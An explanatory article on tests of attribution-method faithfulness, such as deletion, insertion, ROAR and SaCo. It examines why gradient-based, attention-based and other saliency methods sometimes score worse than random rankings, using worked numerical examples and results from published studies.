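# Attribution Methods That Score Worse Than Random on Faithfulness Tests

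## What it means for an explanation to score worse than random

An attribution method scores each part of an input, or each part of a model, for its importance to one particular output. When a neural network labels a photograph "albatross", the method gives every pixel a score, and the scores are usually displayed as a heatmap, or saliency map. When a model rejects a loan application, the method scores income, age and the other inputs. People use these scores to look for faults in models. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2022) describes a typical worry, that a network which seems to find cancer in X-rays may instead rely on the timestamp that a specialist cancer centre prints in the corner of its images. Someone who inspects the saliency map hopes to notice this.

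Attribution scores are supposed to match what the model relies on. The usual check is to remove or alter the parts of the input with the highest scores and measure how the output changes. A random ranking is a natural baseline because it contains no information about the model. Some attribution methods score worse than this baseline on some tests.

### What attribution methods compute

An attribution method takes a model f and an input x with d features, and returns d numbers, one per feature.

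The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount. It takes little compute, but it can miss features that clearly matter. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened. Researchers call this saturation. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. At x = 1 the score is still 0.034, and a feature whose value is zero scores zero however much the model depends on it.

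Integrated gradients avoids saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x. The user picks the baseline to represent "nothing there", often a black image. The method multiplies each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), and the feature in the example gets its full 0.993. However, the scores depend on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey obtain scores of ½ and ½ from the baseline (0, 0) but 0 and 1 from the baseline (1, 0), and both results are correct relative to their baselines.

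SHAP scores features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If features are added one at a time in random order, a feature's score is the average change in the output when it is added. For most kinds of model, computing this exactly for d features takes about 2^d evaluations, which is impractical beyond 20 features or so. SHAP software therefore estimates the average from a sample. Occlusion is a cruder method that covers one patch of the input at a time, reruns the model and records the drop in the output.

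Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention weights to mix information from different words or image patches. Many readers have taken these weights as importance scores, which need no extra computation. Sarpong and Commey summarise the objection that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction. For graph neural networks, which process molecules, social networks and other sets of linked points, an explanation is a subgraph, meaning a small selection of points or links that supposedly account for the prediction.

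Other methods score the parts of the model itself. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) does this for reward models, which rate answers during the training of a language model. Their layers add their outputs into a running total, and the final rating is a weighted sum of that total. The method can therefore score each of 64 components by its own term in the sum.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks. When two methods explained the same prediction, the Spearman rank correlation between their scores had a median below 0.5. Spearman's coefficient runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones, and averages 0 for unrelated orders.

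### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model relies on, while plausibility is how convincing they look to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge's trust rests on something unrelated to how the model reached its prediction. They think this may be the worst case, worse than an explanation that nobody finds convincing.

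People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would already need to understand the model. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and do better at their task, even though the highlights were chosen at random.

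It is easy to make the same mistake with images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without using any model, and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. A faithful map can also look wrong. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a faithful map highlights the road, and would score lower when compared with a box around the car.

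Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. Different proxies can lead to different conclusions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out for language models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for grading faithfulness on a scale. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails, and a yes-or-no test would too easily judge it unfaithful. A random ranking provides one fixed reference point on such a scale.

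### Deletion, insertion and the controls

A part's intervention effect is the measured change in a model's output when someone removes, replaces or alters that part. Most faithfulness tests compare attribution scores with intervention effects.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores now commonly used for images. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the model's output against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the output fall sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty input in the same order, and a larger area is better. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) show a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27, which they interpret to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before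 the classifier no longer detects the bird at all.

"Removing" a pixel means overwriting it with another value, and the choice of value matters. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred picture, because an oval patch of real pixels on a plain canvas might lead the classifier to predict "balloon". Either way, the altered images differ from those in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. One remedy, called ROAR, is to delete the top-ranked features from all the data and train a new model.

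Another kind of test alters one part at a time, records the effect of each intervention, and computes the rank correlation between the effects and the scores. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) use a related test in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. They overwrite one group of pixels at a time and compute a coefficient between −1 and +1. The coefficient is positive when groups with higher scores generally have larger effects, and it averages 0 for random scores.

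None of these numbers means much alone, because a deletion area of 0.27 may be excellent or poor depending on how quickly the classifier would fail on that image anyway. Careful studies therefore run the same test on a control, such as a random ranking. An early example, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), overwrote 100 small regions of each image with noise, first in the orders given by three heatmap methods and then in random order. It used 5,040 images from each of two collections.

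A content-blind control is a ranking or map, not necessarily random, made without looking at the model. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) includes an edge map alongside random scores. For its edge map, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) scores each pixel by the average absolute difference in intensity between it and its eight neighbours. A control can also be a plain box. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), a box in the centre of the picture located the object with an error rate of 46.3%, against 59.7% for a box around the whole image and 36.9% for the trained method under test. Controls like these are harder to beat than chance, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and objects have outlines.

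### Three meanings of "worse than random"

"Worse than random" can refer to three results, none of which implies the others. A method's test score may fall below the average for random rankings. For example, its deletion curve may drop more slowly than theirs. The scores the method assigns may have a negative rank correlation with the intervention effects. Or the method may score below a content-blind control such as an edge filter. Losing to an edge filter is often the mildest of these, since the filter may do much better than chance, and a method that loses to it can still score well above a random ranking.

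A small model, f = 4a + 3b + 2c + d, illustrates the difference. All four inputs equal 1, and deleting an input replaces its value with 0. The output starts at 10, and deleting a, b, c or d lowers it by 4, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The table gives the output before any deletion and after each one. The area is the average height of the curve that joins those points with straight lines.

| Order of deletion | Output at each stage | Area under the curve | Rank correlation with true order |
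|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (true order) | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 3.75 | +1 |
| average of all 24 orders | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| c, d, a, b | 10, 8, 7, 3, 0 | 5.75 | −0.6 |
| d, c, b, a (reverse order) | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 6.25 | −1 |

Random deletion takes away 2.5 on average at every step, so the average curve is a straight line. Hama and colleagues show that the average curve is straight for any additive model, meaning one whose output is a sum of separate contributions from its features.

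Now suppose that a method ranks the features c, d, a, b. Its area of 5.75 is worse than the random average, and its rank correlation is negative. The two measures have to agree in this model because the coefficients are evenly spaced, which makes the area always equal 5 minus 1.25 times the rank correlation. Gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion would all avoid this ranking. With a baseline of 0, each of them returns exactly 4, 3, 2, 1 here, and they differ only when the model contains curved terms or interactions.

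Raising the coefficient of a from 4 to 14 breaks the tie. The output then starts at 20 and the random average becomes 10. The order b, c, a, d now has an area of 10.75, which is worse than random, but its rank correlation is +0.4. The deletion test penalises the order heavily for removing the one big feature third, while rank correlation doesn't depend on how big that feature is.

Interactions between features also change the area that a random order produces. If the output is 10 × a × b × c × d, deleting any one feature takes it to zero, so every order has an area of 1.25. If the output stays at 10 as long as any one feature survives, every order has an area of 8.75. Compared with the straight-line value of 5.0, the first result looks very good and the second very bad, although the ranking made no difference in either case. Finding out how well chance would do therefore requires running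 random orders through the test on the actual model.

### How much could be chance

Of the 24 possible orders of four features, 5 have a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower, so a random ranking would do this badly about 21% of the time. The order c, d, a, b on a single input is therefore no evidence against the method that produced it.

The noise shrinks as the number of features grows. For n features without ties, the rank correlation of a random order has a mean of 0 and a standard error of 1/√(n−1), which is 0.58 for 4 features, 0.33 for 10, and 0.126 for 64. With 64 features, chance is an unlikely explanation only for a coefficient below about −0.25, which is two standard errors below 0.

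For Nadaf's 64 components, the scores on one pair of answers that differed in helpfulness had a rank correlation of −0.445 with the measured effects, about 3.5 standard errors below zero (p = 0.0002). On a pair that differed in safety, the same reward model gave −0.067, about half a standard error below zero (p = 0.598). The helpfulness result is below random. The safety result is no better than random, and its minus sign is not evidence that it is worse. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a network with the effect of pushing the network along each feature. In one of its set-ups, the correlation for importance is +0.256 and remains significant after a correction for multiple tests, so it is weak but above random. The correlation for direction is −0.054, which is not significant after the correction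 and is no better than random. Describing all of these results as "SHAP and similar scores are unfaithful" would hide the most important distinction, which is whether each result is below random, no better than random, or above it.

Testing many inputs also reduces the noise. If the four-feature method had averaged −0.6 over 100 independent inputs, the standard error would be 0.058, and chance could not plausibly explain the result. But this calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. Each of Nadaf's correlations comes from a single pair of answers, so even a tiny p-value applies only to that pair. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to matter or not matter together, so an image of 50,000 pixels provides far fewer than 50,000 independent comparisons. Applying the simple formula to raw pixels would make almost any correlation look significant.

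### Misleading rankings and useless ones

Reversing the order c, d, a, b gives b, a, d, c, which has a rank correlation of +0.6 and a deletion area of 4.25, comfortably better than random. Reversing a random order just gives another random order. A method whose scores are reliably negative therefore contains real information about the model with the sign reversed, unlike a method that scores zero, which contains none.

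A reversed ranking is worse than no ranking for a reader who doesn't know it is reversed. The top two features in the ranking c, d, a, b account for 3 of the 10 units of output, while two features picked at random would account for 5 on average. In the X-ray case, someone reading the saliency map would look away from the timestamp, and with more confidence than someone who had no map.

Flipping every ranking works only if the sign of the relationship between scores and intervention effects stays the same from input to input. Checking this requires measuring the effects, which are then a better guide than the scores.

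### Method, test or mismatch

A method that scores below random is sometimes bad, but the score does not show this by itself. For example, adding a minor feature y to the saturated curve from earlier gives f = 1 − e^(−5x) + 0.1y, with both inputs at 1. Removing x lowers f by 0.993 and removing y lowers it by 0.1, but the gradient is 0.034 for x and 0.1 for y, so the gradient ranks the minor feature first. If a model has saturated on all the features it relies on most, the same mechanism can push the whole ranking towards its reverse.

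In other cases the test is at fault. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that answers "yes" if either of two features is present. When an input has both, whichever feature the experimenter deletes first appears useless, because the other is enough to produce a "yes". In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a network by hand so that they knew which pixels counted, and made it behave erratically on unfamiliar colours to imitate a trained network. They concluded that the usual tests based on altering the input are unreliable. Wu and colleagues tested ordinary vision transformers and found that random scores beat some leading methods on common removal-based measures. These methods included Partial LRP and Transformer Attribution, which trace the output back through the network layer by layer. On Wu and colleagues' own coefficient, the same two methods reached 0.31 and 0.39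 on ImageNet, a standard image collection, while random scores stayed near zero. At least one of those tests is misleading about these methods, and the label "worse than random" depends on which test a study used.

Sometimes the method and the test are also both sound but measure different things. Integrated gradients with a black baseline measures each pixel's contribution relative to black, while a deletion test that overwrites pixels with noise measures it relative to noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that the ranking of methods on deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to the replacement value.

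Signs cause a simpler mismatch. Suppose f = 4a + 3b − 5c, with all inputs at 1. A perfect method returns 4, 3 and −5. If the experimenter ranks the features by these signed scores and compares that ranking with the sizes of the intervention effects (4, 3 and 5), the most influential feature, c, comes last and the rank correlation is −0.5. Ranking by absolute value instead gives a correlation of +1.

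## Deletion and insertion tests on an unchanged model

Deletion and insertion tests alter the input and leave the trained model unchanged. They need only some extra runs of the model for each input, so researchers can apply them to thousands of images. These tests have produced many of the results in which a random ranking scores better than an attribution method.

### The procedure and its formulas

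A deletion test overwrites an input's features in order from highest to lowest rank, and each feature stays overwritten for the rest of the test. With images, one step usually overwrites many pixels. After each step, the experimenter runs the model on the altered input and records the output for the class the model originally predicted. The experimenter then condenses these outputs into one number.

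Let f₀ be the output on the intact input and fₖ the output after k steps. The older summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which Samek and colleagues introduced in their study of heatmaps from 2015. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it as

AOPC = (1/N) · [(f₀ − f₁) + (f₀ − f₂) + … + (f₀ − f_N)]

This is the average drop in the output, so higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used the area under the curve in *RISE* in 2018. If straight lines join the points and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, that area is

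Deletion = (1/N) · [f₀/2 + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_(N−1) + f_N/2]

and lower is better. When the test continues until no feature is left, the two summaries always agree about which ranking is better, because AOPC = f₀ − Deletion + (f₀ − f_N)/2N, and f₀ and f_N are the same for every ranking. In the earlier example, f = 4a + 3b + 2c + d, the AOPC is 7.5 for the true order, 6.25 on average for random orders and 5.5 for the poor order c, d, a, b, which matches the verdict of the deletion area. Many studies stop before all the features are gone. The final output then depends on the ranking, and the two summaries can disagree.

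The insertion score is the same area, computed from the outputs as the features are restored, and higher is better. If both tests use the same replacement value, restoring the top k of N features produces the same input as deleting the N − k lowest-ranked ones, so insertion is a lowest-first deletion test run backwards. Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion and insertion scores differ in replacement value as well as in order.

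Researchers who work on text usually call the highest-first version of AOPC "comprehensiveness" and the lowest-first version "sufficiency", but some vision papers use "comprehensiveness" for the lowest-first version.

### Methods that lost to a random order

Wu and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on three vision transformers, using images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their random control draws each pixel's score from a uniform distribution. On the older removal-based measures, this control scored better than Partial LRP, Transformer Attribution and the attention-based ATTCAT. Wu and colleagues chart these results as averages over the three models, with rescaled axes, so it is hard to judge how far below random the methods scored.

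In one example, they removed the pixels of a linnet photograph in ten steps, in the orders given by Transformer Attribution, by raw attention weights and by random scores. With all three orders, the model's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, and it stayed that low. Steps 3 to 10 therefore contribute at least 0.72 to the AOPC whatever the ranking, so only the first two steps can distinguish a good method from chance.

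A second group, He, Chen and colleagues, found the same problem in ResNet18, an ordinary convolutional network (*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, 2023). They applied ten attribution methods and removed the 10% of features that each method ranked highest in each image. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain photographs of objects, removing a random 10% lowered the model's output more than removing the features chosen by most of the methods. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, integrated gradients, one of its variants, and occlusion did clearly better than the other methods, and random removal did not have the largest effect. They call the problem random dominance and say that it mainly affects complex data.

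In their example with text, deleting the 20% of words that a gradient-based saliency method ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72.33%, and integrated gradients gave 72.39%. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13%. This is one text and one random selection, and another selection might have lowered the score much less. The image results are stronger evidence because they cover a test set.

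### Why scattered deletions do more damage

He et al. blame distribution shift. They ran a detector for unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, and it flagged 10.15% of the original test images, 64.24% of the images with the top-ranked features removed, and 99.99% of the images made by pasting the top features onto a black image. A model's output on such altered images reflects both the missing features and the unfamiliarity of the image.

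Random deletion makes a picture particularly unfamiliar because image classifiers typically start by comparing neighbouring pixels in small windows, and scattered deletions affect many more of these windows than a compact deletion does. If an experimenter deletes 10% of the pixels in a 224-by-224 image as one square, about 71 pixels on each side, the deletion affects roughly 11% of all the 3-by-3 windows. If the deleted pixels are scattered at random, each window has a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of losing no pixels, so about 61% of the windows are affected. For 5-by-5 windows, the figures are about 12% for the square and 93% for scattered pixels. Scattered deletion therefore creates false edges almost everywhere, including on parts of the object that a compact deletion would have left unchanged.

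The contrast is even sharper for the vision transformers that Wu and colleagues tested, which cut an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Deleting a random 10% of pixels removes about 26 of the 256 pixels in a typical patch and leaves almost no patch intact. Attention-based methods score whole patches and then spread the scores smoothly over the pixels, so deleting their top 10% removes a few solid regions and leaves most patches intact. A method that correctly picks out a bird's head can therefore score worse than random, because the model may still recognise the bird from a wing when the head is deleted, but may recognise nothing when pixels are deleted across the whole picture.

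The same mechanism might explain the conflicting results for integrated gradients, which scores individual pixels and tends to produce grainy maps. It was the best of the ten methods on three measures that remove the highest-ranked pixels first, and the worst on the one that removes the lowest-ranked first. Deleting pixels in a grainy pattern does a lot of damage in either order, which helps a method's score when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and hurts it when the lowest-ranked are.

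A fairer control would remove features in the same shapes as the method does, for example by ranking whole patches at random or using the saliency map of a different image. I expect many below-random results for region-based methods would disappear with such a control, but neither study ran one.

### Altering one group of pixels at a time

Wu and colleagues' coefficient, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), sorts the pixels by score and divides them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. For each group, the experimenter adds up the scores, replaces only that group's pixels with the image's mean value, and records the drop in the model's confidence. SaCo then compares every pair of groups. The difference between their total scores counts as positive if the group with the higher total caused at least as large a drop, and as negative otherwise. SaCo is the sum of these signed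 differences divided by the sum of their absolute values.

For example, take three groups with total scores of 5, 3 and 1 that lower the confidence by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so that pair contributes −2. The other two pairs are in the right order and contribute +4 and +2. SaCo is then 4/8, or 0.5.

Scattered damage no longer helps the random control, because each random group damages the image about equally and the order of the drops is random. With ten groups on ImageNet, ATTCAT scored 0.36, which is also above chance, like Transformer Attribution and Partial LRP. Raw attention scored 0.18 and integrated gradients 0.16, both weak but above random. Two other variants of LRP scored 0.012 and 0.016. Wu and colleagues give no error bars, but these two scores are best read as no better than random.

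SaCo scores also depend on the number of groups used. Transformer Attribution scores 0.57 with five groups and 0.29 with twenty, and one of the weak LRP variants falls from 0.016 to −0.020 when the number of groups goes from ten to twenty. Because SaCo alters one group at a time, if either of two groups is enough for the model, each looks useless by itself. Random maps score 0, which shows that SaCo can detect a map with no information, but not that it ranks informative maps correctly. Its rankings correlate at only about 0.2 with those of the older measures, which correlate at 0.48 with one another.

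### The choice of replacement value

*Back to the Baseline* reports evidence that deletion rankings depend on the replacement value. An experimenter could therefore pick a replacement that favours a particular method. The paper tests over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet images, all with the same ResNet50 classifier. The replacements include noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image that keep only some of its frequencies.

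Even in linear models, the best-scoring method depends on how the test changes the features. *Back to the Baseline* includes a proof that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE give the best possible deletion score when the test replaces features with zero. When the test adds uniform noise to the features instead, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

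A model with three features shows how much a test result can vary. Let f = 3a + 2b + c, with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 6, so the output is 13. Ranking the features by gradient gives the order a, b, c.

- If deletion sets a feature to zero, the three deletions lower the output by 3, 4 and 6. The gradient's order gives an area of 7.5, against 6.5 for random orders and 5.5 for the reverse order. The gradient has produced the worst ranking possible.
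- If deletion lowers a feature by 1, the drops are 3, 2 and 1. The gradient's order now gives 9.33, against 10 for random orders and 10.67 for the reverse. It has produced the best ranking possible.

The model, the input and the scores are all unchanged. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but the first test measures the effect of large ones.

No replacement is obviously right, because those that remove information effectively also tend to push the image far from the training data. *Back to the Baseline* documents this trade-off for all the existing replacements it tests. For most of them, the classifier confidently predicts some class even when the replacement fills the entire image. The paper proposes optimising an image for each model so that it produces no activity in the model's second-to-last layer. Using this image as the replacement improves the trade-off.

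Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings across 11 replacements for the removed pixels and 14,000 explanations. However, about 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still far from the training data, so a method can score well by restoring whatever makes the image resemble that data soonest. About 80% of the deletion score accumulates on images closer to the training data.

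### Removal order, model and dataset

Highest-first and lowest-first removal should rank methods similarly if both measure faithfulness. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, checked this with eight methods on CIFAR-10. With a fixed replacement value and no retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.01, so one ranking did not help predict the other. They then replaced each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the alteration harder to detect. The correlation rose to 0.54. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how they had filled in the removed pixels.

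In the version of the experiment that retrains the classifier, the SmoothGrad variant of integrated gradients came last of four variants when the top-ranked pixels were removed first, but came first when the bottom-ranked pixels were removed first. Those results used a fixed replacement value. With the neighbour-based replacement, the SmoothGrad variant came first in both cases.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), by Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, compared tests of this kind with one another, without retraining. Rong and colleagues, who were following up that paper, describe the agreement it found as "alarmingly low". When tests agree so little, a single one is weak grounds for rejecting a method.

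The rankings of attribution methods also change with the model and dataset. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), ranked eight methods in 26 settings that combined six convolutional networks, four datasets and both removal orders. They counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong. When they changed only the network, 2 of 18 comparisons reached that level, and when they changed only the dataset, 5 of 18 did. None of the nine comparisons between removal orders reached it. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, was among the best methods for the VGG-19 network on ImageNet but third from last for the same architecture on photographs of food. But rankings stayed nearly the same between checkpoints from a single training run.

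The neighbour-based replacement did not solve this. Duan and colleagues used it in four of their settings, and none of the resulting rankings correlated strongly with another. They recommend averaging over many settings, and their combined leaderboard puts gradient times input first with a score of 2.32 and deconvolution last with −3.97. These scores compare the eight methods with each other and not with a random ranking, so deconvolution's negative score does not show that it is worse than random.

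### Normalised scores for text

Like the deletion area, AOPC depends on how the model combines its features. Edin and colleagues showed this with four small models, each of which outputs 1 when its four inputs all equal 1. They calculated the lowest and highest AOPC possible for any order of removing the inputs. The table adds the average over all 24 orders.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Random average | Highest AOPC | Random average after normalising |
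|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.7(a or b) + 0.3(c or d) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.7(a and b) + 0.3(c and d) | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.67 |

An AOPC of 0.60 is perfect for the third model, slightly below random for the first two and impossible for the fourth. Real language models differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC across models without accounting for these differences.

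The proposed remedy, normalised AOPC, subtracts the lowest possible score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. Finding these limits exactly means trying every order of features, which is feasible only for texts of about a dozen words. For longer texts, a beam search estimates the limits by building orders one feature at a time and keeping only the most promising few. Normalising often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the ranking of methods within each model.

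Normalising the scores can't replace a random control. The last column of the table shows that the random average is 0.33 for one model and 0.67 for another, so a normalised score of 0.5 doesn't reliably indicate random performance. Normalising also can't change whether a method scores worse than random on a given input, because it rescales the method's score and the random average in the same way.

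### Trend tests

Three trend tests by He and colleagues avoid deletion altogether and check whether an explanation changes in step with the model. For the first, they train a model to give a chosen label whenever a small white square appears in the corner of an image, and save copies of the model during training. As the probability of the chosen label rises, a faithful method should include more of the square among its top 10% of features. The score is the correlation between these two trends. The second test uses the finished model and pastes in between 10% and 100% of the square. The third uses no square, and compares how much the top features change between saved copies with how much the training loss changes.

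On CIFAR-10, where random deletion had beaten most methods, integrated gradients averaged 0.62 over the three tests. Occlusion and a smoothed variant of integrated gradients both averaged 0.71. This is good evidence that the deletion test gave misleading scores for at least these methods, but it isn't conclusive, because the three tests have weaknesses too. In the second test, a filter that marks the brightest pixels would also cover more of the white square as more of it appeared, and would do well without using the model. The first test is stricter because the image stays the same while the model changes, so the filter's output would not change.

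### Studies in which attribution beat chance

Attributions sometimes beat random orders in deletion and insertion tests. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, trained a convolutional network on 174,685 grocery sales series and tested attributions for 30 series drawn at random. Masking the days and promotions in order of importance changed the forecast faster than masking them in random order. The average gap between the two curves was 0.217 for deletion (p = 0.00003) and 0.271 for insertion (p = 0.003). Both gaps stayed significant when Kechyn repeated the evaluation with five random samples of background data.

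Attribution did clearly better than random on average, but the gaps varied a lot between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, attribution would do worse than random on about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Sales data may also suit the test better than photographs do. Kechyn filled missing days with zero sales before training, so the training data already contained many blank stretches.

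Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, compared gradient-based scores directly with intervention effects. They trained transformers to forecast simulated time series, shifted each input by one standard deviation, and measured the average change in the prediction. The scores and effects were "highly correlated" in both linear and nonlinear data, more strongly in the linear data. The paper shows this in charts but gives no coefficient in the text.

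A shift of one standard deviation keeps the input close to the data the model was trained on, and gradients describe the effect of small changes. In a linear model, the effect of such a shift is the gradient multiplied by the size of the shift. Some of the agreement therefore follows from the design of the test. The agreement still rules out the general claim that gradient-based scores are unrelated to what models do, and it fits the three-feature example above, in which the gradient was perfect for small changes and the worst choice for large ones.

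### Interpreting a score below random

A deletion score worse than random shows that removing the top-ranked features changed the model's output less than removing random ones, for the replacement value and step size used. Anyone who wants to change the output by overwriting features in that way would do better to pick them at random. It is harder to tell whether the ranking misrepresents how the model handled the original input, but repeating the test in the opposite order helps.

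Removing the lowest-ranked features first can distinguish between two explanations for a worse-than-random score. If the method has importance backwards, these are the features the model depends on, and the output should collapse faster than under random removal. If the method is sound but marks compact regions, the output should hold up longer, because the object is left in place.

Removing a compact blob in a random place would also cause less scattered damage than removing random pixels, so this check needs a control that removes regions of the same shape. A method that scores worse than this control in both orders, with several replacement values and on many inputs, probably does rank importance backwards. Neither Wu and colleagues nor He and colleagues report a result that strong for any method they tested.

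## Deleting features and retraining the model

When a classifier fails on an image with missing pixels, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar look of the image. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", which aims to separate the two causes by training a new network on images with the same kind of deletions. Several widely used attribution methods did worse on ROAR than a random ranking, and researchers disagree about whether the methods or the test is to blame.

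### The ROAR experiment

ROAR uses an attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image for a trained classifier. The experimenter replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the mean colour, then trains a new network with the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy is better for the attribution method, because it means the rest of the image could not make up for the deleted pixels. A method scores below random if its deletions leave the new network more accurate than random deletions do.

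Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). For each ranking and dataset, they made two versions at each of five deletion levels, one with the top-ranked pixels deleted and one with only those pixels kept, for a total of 540 altered datasets. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on each, 2,700 in all.

Random deletion did surprisingly little harm once networks were retrained on the altered images. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 76.68%. With a random 90% of the pixels deleted, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from testing it on a kind of image it had not been trained on. The remaining 10% of a 224-by-224 image is about 5,000 pixels, as many as in a 71-by-71 thumbnail, and a network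 can learn to recognise objects from that.

Gradients and integrated gradients scored below random at every level of removal on all three datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy on ImageNet was 66.75% for gradients and 68.20% for integrated gradients, compared with 63.53% for random deletion. The gap was much wider on Birdsnap, where the corresponding figures were 56.08%, 60.30% and 38.12%. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each layer, was slightly better than random with 10% removed and worse at every higher level.

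SmoothGrad often made attributions score worse. When Hooker and colleagues applied it to gradients on Birdsnap and removed the top 90% of pixels, the retrained networks still reached 65.02% accuracy, almost as much as the 66.65% on clean photographs. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients. With 90% of pixels removed on ImageNet, they brought accuracy down to 11.09% and 10.41%.

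Squaring the scores without averaging also helped, lifting all three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring removes a score's sign, so the improvement suggests that the signs were partly responsible for the poor results.

An edge filter is a useful control because it uses the image but ignores the model. With 90% of features removed, it left accuracy at 65.94% on ImageNet and 44.33% on Birdsnap, so it also scored below random. A ROAR score below random is therefore not enough to show that a method ranks features in reverse order of their importance to the model.

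### Duplicate information

Accuracy can also stay high because the input contains the same information twice. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies on "great", a faithful method ranks that word first. But once the word is deleted, a new model can learn to use "liked" and do just as well.

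Duplicate features can even make a perfectly faithful ranking score worse than random. Suppose features A and D each reveal the label, and two other features are noise. The original model relies heavily on A, slightly on the noise and not at all on D, so a faithful ranking puts A first and D last. Deleting the top two features leaves D in place, and the retrained model is always right. Deleting two features at random removes both A and D one time in six, leaving only noise. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that ignore some of their inputs, but argue that it does not arise for deep networks, which can use all of them.

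Madsen and colleagues address this by recomputing the scores after each round of deletion and retraining, so that a faithful method can find "liked" once the model has started using it. They tried this on eight text datasets. On one, made up of long documents about diabetes, gradients beat random deletion only when the scores were recomputed. They conclude that when a method fails to beat random deletion in ordinary ROAR, its faithfulness is unknown.

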